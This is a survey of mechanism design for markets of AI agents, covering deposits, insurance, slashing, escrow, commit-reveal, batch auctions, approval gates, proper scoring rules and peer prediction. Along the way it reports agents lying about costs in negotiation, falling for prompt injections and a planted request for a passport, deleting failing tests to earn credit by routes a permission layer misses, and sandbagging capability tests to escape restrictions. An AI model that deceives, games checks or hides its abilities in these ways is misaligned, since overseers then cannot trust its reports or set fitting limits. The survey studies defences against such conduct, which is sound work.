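A fine cannot take more than the offender has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed parties who can cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes him liable for $30,000.

Suppose the market checks 20% of data sets and announces a penalty of 150, but the seller's agent belongs to a company that has only 80 to lose besides the price of 100. Faking the data costs the company 0.2 × 180 = 36 on average and saves it 50, so it gains 14. Raising the announced penalty to 1,500 would not change this, because the company would still have only 80 to lose besides the price. An operator can create this situation deliberately by keeping its profits in one company and its agents in another.

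Shavell found that parties that cannot pay for all the harm they might cause take on too many risky activities and take too little care over them. An electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage, and then spend too little on its safety. A negligence rule, which holds a party liable only if it took too little care, reduces the second problem, because a party that takes proper care is not liable. But somebody then has to decide what counts as proper care. Polinsky and Shavell note that under strict liability, which applies whether or not the party was at fault, the enforcer needs to know only the harm, which is a considerable advantage when the cause of an AI agent's behaviour is so hard to establish.

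### Deposits, operator liability and insurance

A deposit ensures that the seller can pay the penalty, because the money is set aside before the sale. But it also excludes honest sellers who have little cash. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars, although the expected loss is only about $100,000. Requiring every owner to have $2 million would exclude some who could pay the $100,000 and would have run the plant with reasonable care. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents could pledge computing time instead of cash. It also suggests holding the buyer's payment in escrow until someone has verified the work, which secures the refund that the deterrence condition assumes.

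An agent's deposit should grow with the amount that customers entrust to it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either earn fees or run off with part of its customers' money. Suppose it could steal 600 or earn an honest fee of 50, and that starting again after a theft would cost it 50. It would lose its whole deposit if it stole, and would pay 2% of the deposit to keep it in place if it stayed honest. If the agent considers only immediate profit, it prefers theft unless the deposit is at least (600 − 50 − 50)/0.98, or about 510. The holding cost raises the required deposit slightly because it reduces the profit from honesty.

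Operator liability puts all of the operator's assets at risk without locking any of them up. Shavell argues that extending liability to another party reduces risk to the extent that this party has assets at stake and can control the injurer. An operator has that control over its agent. *The Agent Economy* (2026) objects that human sponsors who bear full liability will control their agents tightly and so limit what the agents can achieve. But closer control is much of what a market designer wants from liability. *The Agent Economy* still recommends starting with sponsor liability and gradually shifting to insurance and deposits.

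Liability does little to deter cheating if nobody can find the agent's operator. Hadfield and Koh consider requiring every agent that transacts to be registered to an identified person or organisation that is legally accountable for everything it does. This would go further than the ordinary law of agency, which limits a principal's liability to acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority. The limits of that authority are hard to determine when the agent is told only to make a million dollars.

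Compulsory insurance turns a large, uncertain loss into a regular premium that even an operator with few assets has to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that the insurance has to be compulsory because parties have no reason to insure against liabilities they could never be made to pay. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who bought $100,000 of cover would spend 70% of the premium on losses he would not otherwise have borne. The paper also cites studies of environmental liability that found strong evidence of this problem and evidence that mandatory insurance can help.

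Insurance can also weaken the incentive to be careful, because the insurer pays for the harm. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, concludes that compulsory insurance tends to encourage care when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and to discourage it otherwise. In his 1986 model, fully insured parties take no care if their insurers can't observe it.

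With a 20% chance of detection and a penalty of 150, each fake costs the insurer 0.2 × 250 = 50 on average. If agents faked data sets as often as they cheated in Gray Swan's tests, the insurer would have to charge 0.40 per sale to cover the most reliable model and 31.40 to cover the least reliable. The difference of 31 cancels the extra profit a seller makes by using the less reliable model. If the insurer can't tell the models apart and charges everyone the same premium, the seller keeps that extra profit.

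Insurers are already introducing liability products for AI, according to *Acting with AI* (2026). The paper warns that insurance alone may encourage carelessness unless liability depends on steps such as verifying the limits on an agent. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) works on the measurements that insurers would need, relating expected losses to an agent's observed behaviour and to how a customer uses it. Insurers of other digital risks have long struggled with sparse incident records and losses that hit many customers at once.

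### Forfeiting a deposit on a blockchain

Someone has to hold the deposit and decide when the seller loses it. A marketplace can do both, but then everyone has to trust the marketplace. Some recent proposals instead use a blockchain, a shared record on many computers that no single party can rewrite. A smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain, holds the deposit and pays it out under rules fixed in advance. Taking a seller's deposit this way is called slashing.

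In the system that Hua and colleagues built, an agent's provider registers a promise, for example that an email assistant will write only to addresses on a list. The provider also sets a payout for each violation and deposits a reserve to fund the payouts. Software records every tool call the agent makes, such as sending an email or making a payment. After each call, it sends the user a signed code computed from the records. If anyone altered the records, the code would no longer match them.

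A user who suspects a violation files a claim and posts a bond. The provider has three days to send the full records to an independent verifier, who compares them with the codes and applies the rule. If the agent broke the promise, the smart contract pays the user and returns the bond. Otherwise, the provider receives the bond. If the records are missing or altered, the user wins, so the provider gains nothing by hiding evidence.

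Hua and colleagues tested the system on three sets of simulated tasks, and it detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. It caught more than 90% of successful prompt injections, where a promise could specify the forbidden link or recipient, but only 16% to 19% of the runs in which customer-service agents broke company policy, often because the customer's consent appeared only in ordinary conversation. When the researchers changed the software so that agents recorded consent in a fixed format, the detection rate for the customer-service runs rose to between 58% and 63%, and the overall rate rose to 79.8%. About 7% of the runs without a violation set off false alarms.

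Such rates can be used in the deterrence condition. Suppose that every buyer who received a fake filed a claim, and that fakes were as hard to prove as policy violations by one of the customer-service models. With the original records, which exposed 16.3% of that model's violations, the penalty would have to be about 207. With the better records, which exposed 62.6%, losing the price would be enough to deter cheating. Better records could thus remove the need for a deposit of about twice the price of the goods.

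The records could show whether the seller's agent had downloaded the data from the promised source, but not whether that source was accurate. A promise that the data will be "useful" is too subjective for the system to enforce. Hua and colleagues also assume that the provider installs the recording software faithfully. They point out that a provider could pose as its own customer, provoke a violation and collect the reserve before any real customer claims it.

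*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) sorts claims by who can vouch for the evidence. A claim can be settled automatically if it rests on public data that anyone can check or on a receipt signed by the service where the agent acted, such as a database host. If only the operator's own software signed the receipt, the claim goes to arbitration. A buyer's unsupported statement that a data set is fake would also not trigger an automatic payout.

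Even an automatic claim stays open to challenge for a set period. A challenger posts a bond, wins the claimant's bond if the claim is false, and loses its own if the claim is sound. With bonds of 100 on each side and an inspection cost of 20, challenging pays only for someone at least 60% sure that the claim is false. In simulations by Bindschaedler and colleagues, uncompensated losses rose about fivefold when no one challenged inflated claims.

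In the simulations, a deposit of ten times the maximum payout covered eight simultaneous failures but not sixteen, which is a concern when many copies of an agent can make the same mistake. Deposits cut uncompensated losses by about half compared with a system that only authorised actions and tried to undo the damage. An ordinary escrow service with the same payout rule did exactly as well, so the blockchain is worth its added complexity only where the parties cannot agree on anyone to hold the money.

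Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude some kinds of harm from their scheme, including leaked data and irreversible payments, and recommend that an agent should need approval before taking an action that could cause them. Neither party can reliably limit such losses in advance.

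## Changing the rules of trade so that cheating is not possible

Penalties do little to stop a confused agent, or a saboteur that gains more than it forfeits. But if the rules leave no way to do the harm, the agent's motive doesn't matter. *Augmented Mechanism Design* (2026), a note on protecting markets from exploitation, distinguishes rules under which cheating is possible but unprofitable from rules that make a bad outcome "unrepresentable". For example, a shop can fine customers who leave without paying, or it can keep the goods behind the counter until they pay.

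The counter prevents theft but not payment with forged banknotes. Other rules of this kind are just as specific, so a designer has to ask which dishonest act each one prevents, what drawbacks it has and which others it still allows.

### Escrow with a test before payment

With escrow, a third party in the data-set trade holds the buyer's 100 while someone tests the file, then pays the seller if the file passes or refunds the buyer if it fails. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling trades between AI agents, notes that a completed payment does not show that the seller delivered the service, and escrow fills that gap.

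Suppose the test rejects 90% of fakes and passes every genuine set. An honest seller still earns 100 − 60 = 40. A seller that fakes spends 10 and has a 10% chance of receiving 100, so it earns 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 on average, and the market needs no deposit. For a seller that could have done the work, a test that rejected half of all fakes would be enough, because faking would then earn 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40, the same as honesty. The stricter test is needed for sellers with no genuine data, who would profit from faking if the test rejected fewer than 90% of fakes.

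Escrow also protects the buyer from agents that ignore incentives. The buyer now loses 100 on only one fake in ten, so it comes out ahead if more than one set in six is genuine. Without escrow, it needed more than two in three. If the buyer also pays 20 for each test, more than half the sets must be genuine.

Testing every sale costs 20 per sale, nearly four times the 5.3 for the cheapest mix of random checks and deposits. The extra money is worth spending where many sellers' agents are confused, hijacked or malicious. Testing may also reduce honest sellers' profits. If the test wrongly rejected 5% of genuine sets and a seller couldn't sell them elsewhere, its average profit would fall from 40 to 35.

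The rules must also stop a seller from submitting the same fake repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of passing, ten free attempts would give the seller about a 65% chance of passing at least once. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) avoids this by recording the tester's first verdict, so that a second request about the same evidence returns the same answer.

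Someone has to run the test, and *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft escrow standard for the Ethereum blockchain, gives this job to a single evaluator. The buyer locks up the payment, the seller submits its work, and then only the evaluator can release the money to the seller or return it to the buyer. The buyer can't take the data and withdraw its payment unless it is also the evaluator, which the standard allows. But if the evaluator does nothing before the deadline, the buyer gets its money back even if the work was good.

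The buyer and seller must now trust the evaluator instead of each other. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, describes how a seller could bribe an evaluator, secretly run one, or register many, hoping the market picks one of them. A seller that can produce genuine data gains 50 from an approved fake, so it could offer a bribe of almost 50 to an evaluator that earns 20 per test. The evaluator therefore needs a deposit or a reputation to lose, even though the seller no longer does.

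### Exchange in which both sides deliver or neither does

When two agents swap one digital currency for another, they only need to prevent either side from taking the other's money and sending nothing, so nobody has to judge quality. A smart contract can do this by making both transfers in a single transaction, so that if either fails, neither happens. Crapis and colleagues let users attach extra programs to an escrow job for this purpose.

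A trade can still stop partway through even if each step is all-or-nothing. In one of the paper's examples, a client hires an agent to convert currency. The attached program forwards the client's capital to the agent at the start, and the agent can't submit the job until it has deposited the converted money. But if the agent never submits the job, the client gets back only the agent's fee at the deadline. None of the listed steps returns the capital, so the agent could keep it.

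The attached program is a risk because a faulty or malicious one can block the job until the deadline. Crapis and colleagues designed the final refund so that the program cannot block it. A simultaneous exchange also works only if the program can transfer both items, and it does not check their quality. A program could swap the key to an encrypted data set for a payment of 100 even if the records were invented.

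### Committing to a bid before revealing it

An auctioneer who can read sealed bids can cheat. In a second-price auction with bids of 90 and 60, the auctioneer can add a fake bid of 89, which raises the winner's price from 60 to 89. In a first-price auction, a rival who can read the bids can win by bidding a cent more than the highest.

Commit-and-reveal keeps bids hidden until nobody can change them. Each bidder first submits a fingerprint of its bid, computed with a function that is easy to run but practically impossible to reverse. The bidder mixes a random secret into the calculation, because otherwise anyone could run the function on every plausible price and look for a match. After the deadline, each bidder publishes its bid and secret, and anyone can check that the two produce the fingerprint it submitted.

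In an earlier forum post, also called *Augmented Mechanism Design*, Glynn (2026) gives traders eight seconds to commit and two to reveal. A trader that doesn't reveal loses half its deposit. Without this rule, the auctioneer in the example could commit to fake bids of 70, 80 and 89 and reveal only the most profitable one. Preventing one kind of cheating therefore still depends on penalising another. With a deposit of 100, a trader gains by staying silent whenever revealing would cost it more than 50. An honest agent that loses its connection during those two seconds loses the same amount. Bidders can also still agree on their bids before committing.

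### Clearing trades in batches

Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time, as they arrive. Suppose a dealer is offering a share at 101 when news raises its value to 103. The dealer hurries to withdraw the offer while rivals hurry to buy, and the first message to arrive wins, even if only by a microsecond. Every firm therefore has a reason to spend on faster equipment, and dealers charge all their customers more to cover what they lose in these races. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) reports measurements by Aquilina and colleagues, who found that such races made up roughly 20% of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares. Their cost came to a third of the effective spread, a standard measure of what investors pay to trade immediately.

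No one in this race breaks a rule, so fines cannot stop it. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the design of the market and propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, held for example every tenth of a second. The exchange collects all the orders that arrive during the interval, finds one price at which supply meets demand, and makes every trade at that price. The dealer now has until the end of the interval to withdraw its offer. If it is too slow, the rivals who want the share have to outbid each other, which pushes the price the dealer receives up towards 103. Being a microsecond faster no longer helps, except right at the end of an interval.

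The rule change works on any trader, including software that has learned on its own to race. Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026) warn in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* that training adaptive agents to behave well may not be enough, because they may learn whatever a market rewards, such as speed or strategic delay. A market whose agents take several seconds to read a listing would need longer intervals than a stock exchange.

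Longer intervals make traders wait longer, and no new price can form between auctions. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, reviews evidence from Taiwan, whose exchange switched from batches to continuous trading in 2020. Shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices more accurate, while large companies' shares changed little. But faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more. Taiwan had shortened its interval to five seconds by 2014, still fifty times the interval Budish and colleagues suggested, so its experience is better evidence about slow batches than fast ones.

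For batching to end the race, every trade in the batch must also have the same price. Otherwise, whoever controls the order of the trades can profit from it. Ethereum processes transactions in batches every 12 seconds, but the trades in each batch take place one after another at different prices. A "builder" sees the transactions first, chooses their order and can add its own. It can buy just before a customer does, let the customer's purchase push the price up, and sell immediately afterwards.

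### Limits on what an agent can spend and do

Even a simple rule can make up for a trader's lack of skill. Aldridge recounts a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder in which computer programs bid at random. Their market captured nearly as much of the possible gains as one with human traders, but only when a rule forbade the programs to trade at a loss.

AI agents sometimes need the same protection. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, had copies of Claude Sonnet 5 bargain with each other over a single item. In 13 of the 180 negotiations in which the agents didn't know each other's exact values, an agent tried to accept a deal that would have lost it money. The experiment's software blocked all 13. In 11 of them, the agent had recommended rejecting the offer in its written explanation. One buyer valued the item at 41.4 and tried to accept a price of 55 while noting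 that it should "reject instead". A larger penalty would not have helped, because the agent had already worked out the right answer.

A fixed spending limit can't express everything a principal cares about. In Ciliberto and colleagues' system, the parties write their conditions in a formal language. With each action, the agent must submit a mathematical proof that the action meets those conditions. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct. The untrusted agent does most of the computation, because a proof can be hard to find but is easy to check.

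In one example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a trip. The agent may commit at most €2,000, may book only hotels that an agreed AI model rates at least 7 out of 10, and may send the family's passport only to the consulate. It first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The model rates that hotel 5, so no valid proof exists and the booking doesn't happen. Later, someone posing as the visa office emails the agent to ask for the passport, and the agent tries to send it. The Airlock blocks this too, although it can't detect the agency's conflict of interest or the planted instruction.

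Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the conditions hold however malicious the agent is, and formalised the work in the proof-checking language Lean. The guarantee assumes that the Airlock's software is sound and that its descriptions of the outside world are accurate. It also covers only the conditions the parties wrote down. The agency's agent could still spend the whole €2,000 on hotels rated 7 that pay a commission, even if better ones cost half as much. In the data-set trade, a limit of 100 per purchase would cap the buyer's loss on a fake but not prevent it. A designer could give more capable agents looser limits, but agents might then misreport their abilities.

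### Holding large actions for approval

A person can also approve actions before they happen, but Ciliberto and colleagues note that approving all of them defeats much of the purpose of delegating. At three minutes each, checking 100 purchases a day would take five hours. It makes more sense to require approval only for actions that are large or hard to undo. The threshold should apply to the running total of spending, because an agent that needs approval for payments above 100 could otherwise avoid it by splitting a payment of 1,000 into eleven smaller ones.

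Approval stops the agent from making a big mistake alone, as long as the approver knows something the agent doesn't. Someone who sees only the agent's summary and a plausible file would approve the fake data set. The approver needs evidence from another source, such as the result of an independent test.

### A coding agent's software read as a mechanism

*Treating autonomous agents as untrusted participants* describes several of these devices already in use in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose source code became public by accident in March 2026. By one community estimate, which the post treats as rough, less than 2% of the code calls the model and decides what to do. Most of the rest is a "harness" around the model. The harness blocks the agent from changing anything without permission, keeps parallel agents from corrupting each other's work, and holds privileged actions for approval.

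The post interprets this as mechanism design. The harness's builders took selfishness and error as given and, instead of trying to make the model more virtuous, built a structure that "constrains the action space until the bad outcomes stop paying".

Blocking an action does not remove the incentive to take it. If an agent gets credit for passing tests, it still benefits from deleting a failing test, and it may do so through a command that the permission layer does not block. A permission limit therefore has to cover every route to the same result. A large enough penalty can discourage even routes that the designer never thought of, provided that someone detects the result.

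A limit also works only where its enforcer can detect the action. The post acknowledges that the harness runs on the operator's computers while the trade settles on a blockchain, which cannot verify what limits the agent was under. A seller can loosen its own agent's harness at any time, so the buyer can't rely on it. The post raises the question of whether the blockchain could hold and enforce the agent's permissions. That could work for payments, which the blockchain carries out, but it could not stop the agent from inventing records, which happens on the seller's computer.

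The post is unsigned, but it continues a series on the same Ethereum research forum. The third part appeared under the handle "schelling", and the fourth says its author built a trading system called VibeSwap. Glynn presents VibeSwap and the same theory under his own name, so he very probably wrote all of these posts. He therefore has an interest in the designs the series recommends.

### The claim that whole classes of attack disappear

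According to *The Airgap Problem in DeFi*, a blockchain can check the signatures and transfers recorded on it, but not whether one person controls two accounts, whether an event really happened, or whether a participant is acting in good faith. The post accepts that this will not change, but argues that six mechanisms, including commit-and-reveal, can together make every route to hidden cheating unprofitable. The second part of the series, *Augmented Mechanism Design (continuing the airgap series)*, concludes that entire categories of attack are then "dissolved as a class".

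Trading rules can make one narrow category of cheating nearly impossible. When every trade in a batch has the same price, a trader can't get a better price by moving its order forward. Position still matters if there is too little supply to fill every order, and *Closing the first precondition* assigns positions with a shuffle computed from all the traders' revealed secrets. But the last trader to reveal can work out the shuffle both with and without its own secret. If it has several orders in the batch, it can withhold one to improve the position of the others, and only the loss of a deposit discourages it.

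The broader claim fails because, as the series itself explains, a designer must know how much a cheat could gain to make cheating unprofitable by every route, and a blockchain can't detect gains made elsewhere, such as what a rival firm earns if the buyer's research fails. It also can't verify whether anyone really collected the records in a data set. *Introduction to MEV Mitigation* argues that none of the remedies it reviews can solve every problem caused by control over the order of transactions, which is only one of the categories the series covers.

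Glynn has narrowed some of his claims. In replies to the third part, *Extraction Is Conserved*, he conceded that a statement about how many openings a design must close was "too strong and slightly wrong". In the fourth part, he estimates that batch auctions remove one of four sources of unfair advantage, and says that his version has not yet been shown to withstand attackers at scale.

The second part also proposes checking any claim that a rule makes cheating impossible by stating the claim, constructing the worst case, and seeing whether the rule excludes it. Suppose an escrow service promises that buyers will never pay for fake data. The worst case is a fake that passes the test, which happens one time in ten, so the service can promise only to stop nine fakes in ten.

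### Deciding what the agents can see

A market's rules also determine what participants know about each other. Publishing everyone's true costs and values would make some lies impossible. In one negotiation that Erdogan and colleagues recorded, a seller's agent claimed that an offer of 25 was below its cost. Its cost was 22.4, and its private notes show that it knew it would make a profit. The talks failed, although the buyer's final offer of 26 would have left both sides better off.

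But full disclosure can do more harm than such lies. Erdogan and colleagues ran auctions with three buyers and three sellers, all copies of the same model told to maximise their own gains. Each agent submitted one sealed price. The market paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint of their two prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. In one version, the agents saw only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. In another, they also saw the exact values and costs. The table shows the share of the possible gains that five of the ten models achieved over 30 markets.

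| Model | Rankings only | Exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Nine of the ten models, all but Gemini 3.7 Flash, did worse with full disclosure. The auction still paired the right buyers and sellers, and they would have achieved over 99% of the possible gains if every pair had traded. But the agents used the exact figures to demand better prices. In the data-set trade, any price between 60 and 150 benefits both sides. A seller that knows the buyer's value might ask for 140, while a buyer that knows the seller's cost might offer 70. Neither has lied, but the sale falls through and they lose the gain of 90 they would have shared.

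Secrecy was not always better. When agents bartered ten kinds of goods, which makes good exchanges harder to find, exact values improved results for nine of the ten models. In bargaining over a single item, GPT-5.1 reached agreement more often with exact figures (in 93% of negotiations instead of 70% when each side could send two messages), but it divided the gains much less evenly. The results come from simple games with known values, in which the models used little reasoning. The auctions gave agents no chance to adjust their prices, so excessive demands probably did more harm than they would in a market where agents could try again.

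The harm comes from giving exact figures to agents that are competing over the gains. A market could give the figures to a mediator instead, a neutral party that proposes a trade for both sides to accept or reject. Erdogan and colleagues tested this with promising results, but they set the values and costs themselves. A real market would have to ask participants for these figures, even if it published only rankings, and sellers might exaggerate, as in Myerson's example.

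## Getting agents to report what they know and can do

A market operator often needs agents' private information to set a price, a spending limit or a level of inspection. For example, it may need to know how likely a file is to be accurate, how hard a task an agent can handle, or whose interests the agent serves. A second-price auction gets agents to bid honestly, but reports about confidence, observations and abilities need different rules. Which rule to use depends on whether anyone can check a report later.

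### Paying for an honest probability

Suppose a buyer hires an appraiser's agent to estimate how likely a data set is to pass a later full inspection. Under one simple rule, the buyer pays the agent 100 times the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If the agent believes the chance of a pass is 70% and reports that, it earns 70 for a pass and 30 for a failure, or 58 on average. If it claims to be certain of a pass, it earns 100 for a pass and nothing for a failure, or 70 on average, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

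A scoring rule is strictly proper if an agent earns more on average by reporting the probability it believes than by reporting any other. The best-known example, the Brier score of 1950, penalises the square of the error. In a version that pays up to 100, the agent receives 100 − 100 × (report − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. An agent that believes the chance of a pass is 70% can expect the following payments.

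| Reported chance of a pass | Payment if the set passes | Payment if it fails | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 70% | 91 | 51 | 79 |
| 90% | 99 | 19 | 75 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 70 |

Misstating the chance by 0.2 in either direction costs the agent 4 on average, and misstating it by 0.4 costs 16. The buyer doesn't need to know what the agent believes or how good its judgement is.

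The payment must also make it worthwhile to look at the data. An agent that knows only that 70% of sets pass can report 70% for every set and earn 79 without opening a file. If it spends 20 on a check that reveals the answer, it earns 100 − 20 = 80, only 1 more than it would without checking.

### When the report decides what the agent may do

Unlike the appraiser's agent, a seller's agent usually has a stake in the answer. Suppose a market exempts sellers from inspection if they report at least a 90% chance that their file is accurate. The truth about every file comes out eventually, and the market pays by the same scoring rule as before. An agent whose honest estimate is 70% loses 4 on average by reporting 90%. If the exemption is worth 40 to the seller, the agent will exaggerate, and so will one whose honest estimate is only 27%.

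*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves that this conflict is general. With a fixed threshold, an agent gains by exaggerating whenever approval is worth more than the score it loses by reaching the threshold. Larger scores reduce the number of agents that exaggerate but never eliminate them, because an agent just below the threshold has to exaggerate only slightly. The trilemma is that an agent whose honest confidence falls below the threshold on some tasks cannot always choose the most useful action while also reporting its exact confidence and acting without asking permission. It has to ask permission, exaggerate, or choose safer and less useful actions.

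An operator that expects exaggeration can allow for it. Suppose it wants to exempt sellers whose files have at least a two-in-three chance of being genuine, the buyer's break-even point. It multiplies the payments by ten, so that overstating the chance by 0.2 costs a seller 40, exactly what the exemption is worth. It then sets the threshold at 87% instead of 67%. Claiming 87% is worthwhile only for sellers whose honest estimate is above two in three, so the right sellers pass even though many of their reports are false.

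This remedy works only if the exemption is worth the same to every seller and the scores are large enough. With the original payments, the threshold would have to be 130%, which no seller could report. But large scores are also a burden, because after the tenfold increase, a seller that reports 87% and turns out to have a bad file earns about 750 less than the maximum, a shortfall of more than seven times the price of the data set.

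Catching exaggeration from past records is slow. A bound that Lovén and colleagues use implies that about 150 outcomes are enough to detect an overstatement of 0.2 with at most a 5% chance of error in either direction, but an overstatement of 0.1 takes about 600. A common check on confidence reports can also miss misreporting entirely. Suppose an agent is certain that half its files are good and gives the others a 40% chance. If it reports 70% for all of them, 70% will turn out to be good and its record will look perfect, even though the reports can't help a buyer choose between two files.

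A better solution is to replace the interested agent's report with one from a separate critic that is rewarded only for accuracy. The critic has no reason to exaggerate, but it needs to know as much about the task as the agent that carries it out. Alternatively, enforceable rules can require the agent to hand any task below the threshold to a competent person. The paper's experiments confirmed all five hypotheses tested, across three families of language models. They generated several answers and selected the one with the highest score, so they are better evidence about how selection affects confidence reports than about agents that seek permission in a market.

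### Scoring reports against each other

Sometimes nobody learns whether a data set was accurate, so there is no outcome to score reports against. Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues introduced in 2005, scores an agent's report by how well it predicts the report of another agent that looked at the same thing.

Suppose two inspectors' agents examine a data set separately. Each is as likely to find it good as bad, and whatever one finds, the other has an 80% chance of finding the same. The operator treats a report of "good" as an 80% forecast that the other agent will also report "good", and a report of "bad" as a 20% forecast. It pays each agent the Brier score used above. If the other agent is honest, an agent that found the data good earns 84 on average by reporting "good" and 48 by reporting "bad". An agent that found the data bad also averages 84 by reporting truthfully and 48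 by lying.

However, if both agents always report "good" without looking, each earns 96, more than it would earn if both reported honestly. Neither gains by changing its report alone, so this is also an equilibrium. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which reviews the method in an account of AI-assisted research in economic theory, identifies this as one of the method's two weak points. The other is that an agent's own observation must help it predict what the other agent will report. If it does not, a fixed answer does at least as well as an honest one.

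Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt peer prediction to language models. A small model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without any help and then after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert read earns the improvement, measured as

log P(other answer, given this answer) − log P(other answer).

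Subtracting the unaided forecast removes the reward for uninformative agreement. In the inspectors' example, honest reports earn 0.19 on average. If both agents always report "good" and the expert knows this, it already expects "good", so the reports do not improve its forecast and earn zero. An expert that had not noticed the habit would still reward them. Qiu and colleagues prove that when all participants and experts start from the same beliefs, honest answers form an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. If their starting beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately best, provided there are enough participants and experts and their beliefs are representative.

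To test the method, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy without any correct answers being supplied, using an expert with only 135 million parameters. Peer scores from this expert also worked better than asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly.

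A weak expert can be an advantage because it cannot solve the problem alone and has to rely on the answer it reads. A helpful answer therefore improves its forecast a lot, and a misleading one does more damage. In one comparison, an expert with 360 million parameters scored the honest copy of a larger model above the deceptive copy on 80% of questions, while a 7-billion-parameter expert judging copies of itself did so on only 53%. The pattern had exceptions, and one expert ranked a larger model's copies correctly only 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

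Results also depended on the subject. The correlation between peer scores and accuracy was 0.80 across areas of mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A market could rely on peer scores more for calculations than for product descriptions. In one test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models outscored honest ones once they made up at least half the group. The method held up better with a much smaller expert, but it offers no guarantee against collusion. The participating models are all small or old by the standards of late 2026.

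### Abilities that an agent can hide but not fake

An agent can benefit from doing poorly on a test of its abilities. AI developers test models before release and restrict those with dangerous abilities. Bergemann and colleagues cite cases of "sandbagging", in which models deliberately underperformed after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. This can happen even if an agent doesn't understand the situation, because if developers keep retraining models that reveal a problem, the models that remain will tend to be those that don't reveal it.

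Bergemann and colleagues build their theory on the fact that an agent can hide an ability but not fake one. In their theory, a report is anything the designer observes before granting permissions, including test scores, interviews and track records. The agent then receives its permissions or rewards, learns more about the task, and acts. The designer must secure honest reports and obedient actions together, because an agent might fail a test to get a lightly supervised job and then use that job to do something the designer never intended.

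In their example of permission limits, the right action is a number between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of a budget that should go to a purchase, and every value is equally likely. The agent learns this number but the designer doesn't, and the agent prefers an action that is higher by b. The agent cannot choose an action above its ability, and the designer can also impose a limit. The designer's loss is the squared difference between the agent's action and the right one.

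A tight limit prevents overspending but also blocks justified large purchases. The best limit equals the average right action in the cases where the limit takes effect. A limit L takes effect whenever the right action is above L − b, and the average right action in those cases is halfway between L − b and 1. Setting L equal to this midpoint gives L = 1 − b. An agent whose ability is below 1 − b needs no further restriction, so the best limit is the lower of its ability and 1 − b.

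Suppose the agent is equally likely to be weak or strong. The weak agent has an ability of 0.8 and b = 0.1, so its ideal limit is 0.8. The strong agent has an ability of 1 and b = 0.4, so its ideal limit is 0.6. If the designer sets these limits according to test results, the strong agent gains by failing the harder questions to pass as the weak one. The table shows the designer's average loss, multiplied by 1,000.

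| Limits | Loss with the weak agent | Loss with the strong agent | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 117 | 64 |
| 0.8 and 0.6, if the strong agent is honest | 10 | 75 | 42 |
| 0.8 and 0.6, if the strong agent poses as weak | 10 | 88 | 49 |
| 0.71 for both | 15 | 79 | 47 |

The best the designer can achieve is a single limit of about 0.71. The strong agent has a reason to pose as weak unless its limit is at least as loose as the weak agent's. Loosening it further would only increase the loss, so the two limits end up equal. In general, testing adds nothing when more capable agents are more biased.

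If the biases are swapped, the weak agent has b = 0.4 and an ideal limit of 0.6, while the strong agent has b = 0.1 and an ideal limit of 0.9. The strong agent has no reason to hide its ability, because a high score gives it more freedom. The weak agent would like the looser limit but cannot pass the test. The designer does as well as if it knew both agents' abilities and biases.

A market designer cannot assume that agents fit this favourable case. Neither the public goods game nor the Open Agent Bazaar's simulation, both described earlier, showed better reasoners behaving better. An operator that can swap models after admission could also fake ability by taking the test with a strong model and then trading with a cheaper one.

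Uncertainty about an agent's bias justifies a tighter limit, even when the average bias stays the same. If all agents have an ability of 1, the best limit for an agent with a known bias of 0.25 is 0.75. If the agent's bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4, which has the same average, the best limit is about 0.71. Research that helps people understand a model can therefore justify giving it more freedom, even if it does not change the model.

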